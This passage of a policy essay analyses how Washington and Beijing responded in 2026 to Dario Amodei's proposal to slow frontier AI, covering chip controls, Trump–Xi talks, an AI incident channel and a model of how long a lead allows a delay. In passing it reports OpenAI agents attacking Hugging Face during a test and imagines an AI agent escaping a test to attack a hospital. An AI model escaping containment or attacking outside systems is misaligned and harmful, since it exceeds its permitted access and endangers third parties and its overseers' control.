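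### Washington's answer

In September, Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the government to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The chip controls are part of his plan for slowing down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that, on Amodei's account, democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A larger lead would therefore allow a longer slowdown.

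President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown on 14 September, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. He wanted to preserve the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Two months later, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, his administration issued its rule on rented chips, as Amodei had asked. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Nothing suggests that Amodei's essay caused this, but Washington had now taken some of the steps Amodei wanted to hold China back, without accepting his case for slowing American companies down.

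Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. He sounded more flexible afterwards, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He might well object on those grounds to a rule that kept a frontier model off the market for several months.

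The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained why the administration wouldn't slow down. He said that Chinese models were dangerous, that attackers were using them, and that the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier. Any official can make this version of the argument for leading, because it doesn't assume that superintelligence is near. But it supports a lead only in the abilities that matter for defence. An American lab could share a model with the people who protect hospitals and banks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and still delay training the next one.

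Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

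### What did Beijing refuse?

The American and Chinese governments held talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That November, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

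Sullivan thinks Beijing considered these dangers remote because it was focused on using AI throughout the economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this. He says Chinese lab leaders follow American AI closely and have complained of a shortage of computing power. The Los Angeles Times adds that in past negotiations with Washington, Beijing has claimed to be behind and won concessions. Sullivan and Remler are both former American officials describing the other side. But if Beijing thought superintelligence was a long way off in 2024, its delegates had little reason to trade anything for protection against it, and good reason to ask for chips.

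The Geneva meeting didn't lead to the first Trump–Xi talks on AI. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming administration to continue the dialogue but that it wasn't particularly interested. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials quietly explored reviving the talks in May 2026 because Mythos, an American lab's model, had alarmed both governments. The lab's demonstration of what Mythos could do seems to have moved them more than years of warnings had. This somewhat supports the claim that a careful lab at the frontier can produce evidence that persuades others.

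Beijing reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", treating a chief executive's personal essay as American policy. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely. It also published the views of three Chinese researchers, including Xiang Ligang and Xiao Qian. Xiang complained that Amodei was trying to slow the country down and widen the American lead while admitting that he would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models.

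These replies attack the chip controls and Anthropic's motives. In the reported remarks, Chinese officials neither promised nor refused to slow down if the United States did. Beijing's general position is that people should keep control of AI and that countries should write the rules together. At Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had said much the same in July without proposing to slow development. A government can hold that position and still build AI as fast as it can, as Anthropic did for years.

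### An incident channel and a military understanding

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, their governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

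The channel could still prevent a crisis. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two governments could achieve. In his view, China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

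Bessent said that Trump and Xi reached one new understanding in Shenzhen, that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. The understanding also concerns how armies use AI, so a country could follow it while training ever more powerful models. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

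None of these agreements limits AI development. The most recent proposals came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, on 30 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the open questions it mentions for that meeting are about trade.

### How far could the democracies slow down?

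Amodei's rule that democracies can slow only by the size of their lead assumes that Chinese labs would keep their current speed. If Chinese labs depend partly on American advances, an American slowdown would slow them too. If the American lead is L months, the democracies delay by d months, and a share k of that delay also affects Chinese labs, the remaining lead is L − (1 − k)d months. The democracies therefore stay ahead as long as d is less than L/(1 − k).

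The table uses a seven-month lead, which is Epoch AI's average. The values of k are illustrative.

| Share of the delay that also affects Chinese labs | Longest delay before the lead disappears |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 months |
| 25% | about 9 months |
| 50% | 14 months |
| 75% | 28 months |

Amodei's rule corresponds to the first row, but he also thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. With a seven-month lead, the democracies could slow down for a year and stay ahead only if Chinese labs shared at least 42 percent of the delay, and for two years only if they shared at least 71 percent. If Chinese labs would share none of the delay (k = 0), the slowdown he recommends would erase the democracies' lead unless they first made their lead much longer or China agreed to slow down too.

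The best attempt to estimate China's dependence is ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which relies on work by IFP, an American think tank. IFP found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. Based on past progress, it calculated that this alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. It estimated that distillation lets China recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead close to what Epoch measured. ChinaTalk adds other advantages of following others, such as cheaper training data and techniques American labs have already proved, and concludes that the United States could probably restrict its labs' computing power without losing its lead.

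That estimate doesn't give k directly, because it measures how much following has helped in the past, not how much Chinese labs would slow down in the future, but it does make a k of zero look implausible. Anthropic says, however, that its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If those defences last, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also affect them less, because they will already be learning less from American models.

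ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if American labs kept building at full speed but released their models later. Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from, so the true American lead might grow. Later releases would give people more time to fix software before attackers get a better model, but would do much less about a loss of control inside a lab. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a later release wouldn't have prevented the attack.

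Any rule based on a lead also needs a way to measure one. Bauschard points out that one country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or drones. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China could control its own AI. This criticism isn't quite fair, because Amodei does say Chinese projects would run the risk of misaligned AI. But if that risk is high, winning the race wouldn't be much of a reward for the United States either.

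### Was this a fair test of the race?

Some people think these refusals show that the race will continue whatever anyone does. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins, and argues that Amodei's plan would hurt the United States both in the race to superintelligence and in the competition to supply open-weight models. The argument about open-weight models is somewhat persuasive, because China is ahead in them and inspectors can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. But that competition is for users and influence, and losing it wouldn't give China superintelligence.

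The refusals are weak evidence that the race is exogenous, because countries in a stag hunt would also refuse to slow down alone if they expected their rivals to continue. Trump's and Bessent's statements show that they want the United States to stay ahead while China keeps developing AI, but not what either man would do if China offered to stop.

Amodei's proposal was also a poor test of whether Beijing wanted a slowdown. He proposed that the United States should restrict China's chips now, and that the two governments might coordinate later if they could solve verification. He couldn't have offered much more, since no company can lift export controls or speak for Washington. His defenders can add that the democracies can slow down safely before a deal only if they have a lead. That may be true, but accepting the controls would still leave China behind with no guarantee of anything in return,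 so Beijing would have had reason to reject the proposal even if it badly wanted a slowdown.

A fairer test would be an offer from one government to the other, with the same limits on both, inspection of both, and no further tightening of chip controls while both complied. P1 would look much stronger if Beijing rejected that offer. If Washington refused to make it, Americans could hardly say that China had left them no choice.

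The companies' own conduct is clearer evidence against the idea that the race between firms is outside their control. Anthropic chose to wait until January. It had also adopted a policy that excused it from pausing without a significant lead, yet it then delayed its next model when, by its chief executive's account, its American rivals were only a few months away. So Anthropic had some control over its own pace. Its control over the pace of the frontier depends on Google and OpenAI, and Google's autumn releases suggest that caution at two companies is no longer enough to slow the frontier.

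It is too early to know whether the pauses slowed Chinese labs. The pauses lasted weeks, while estimates of how far Chinese labs lag are uncertain by months, so even an equally long Chinese slowdown would be hard to detect. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's delay also affected different stages of work at different times, and other American labs kept releasing models that Chinese developers could study.

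The events of 2026 also complicate the earlier worry that a new lab makes a joint halt less likely because one more party has to agree. Amodei proposed the slowdown, and people listened partly because his company was at or near the front. An insider can fairly say that a small lab far behind the frontier would have had much less influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic also induces others to race. He adds that a company can set an example of good practice from second place, and says Amodei admits this. In the November essay, Amodei denied that his "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. If Mowshowitz is right about second place, Anthropic's influence in 2026 is a reason for it to be close to the frontier, but not necessarily to be first.
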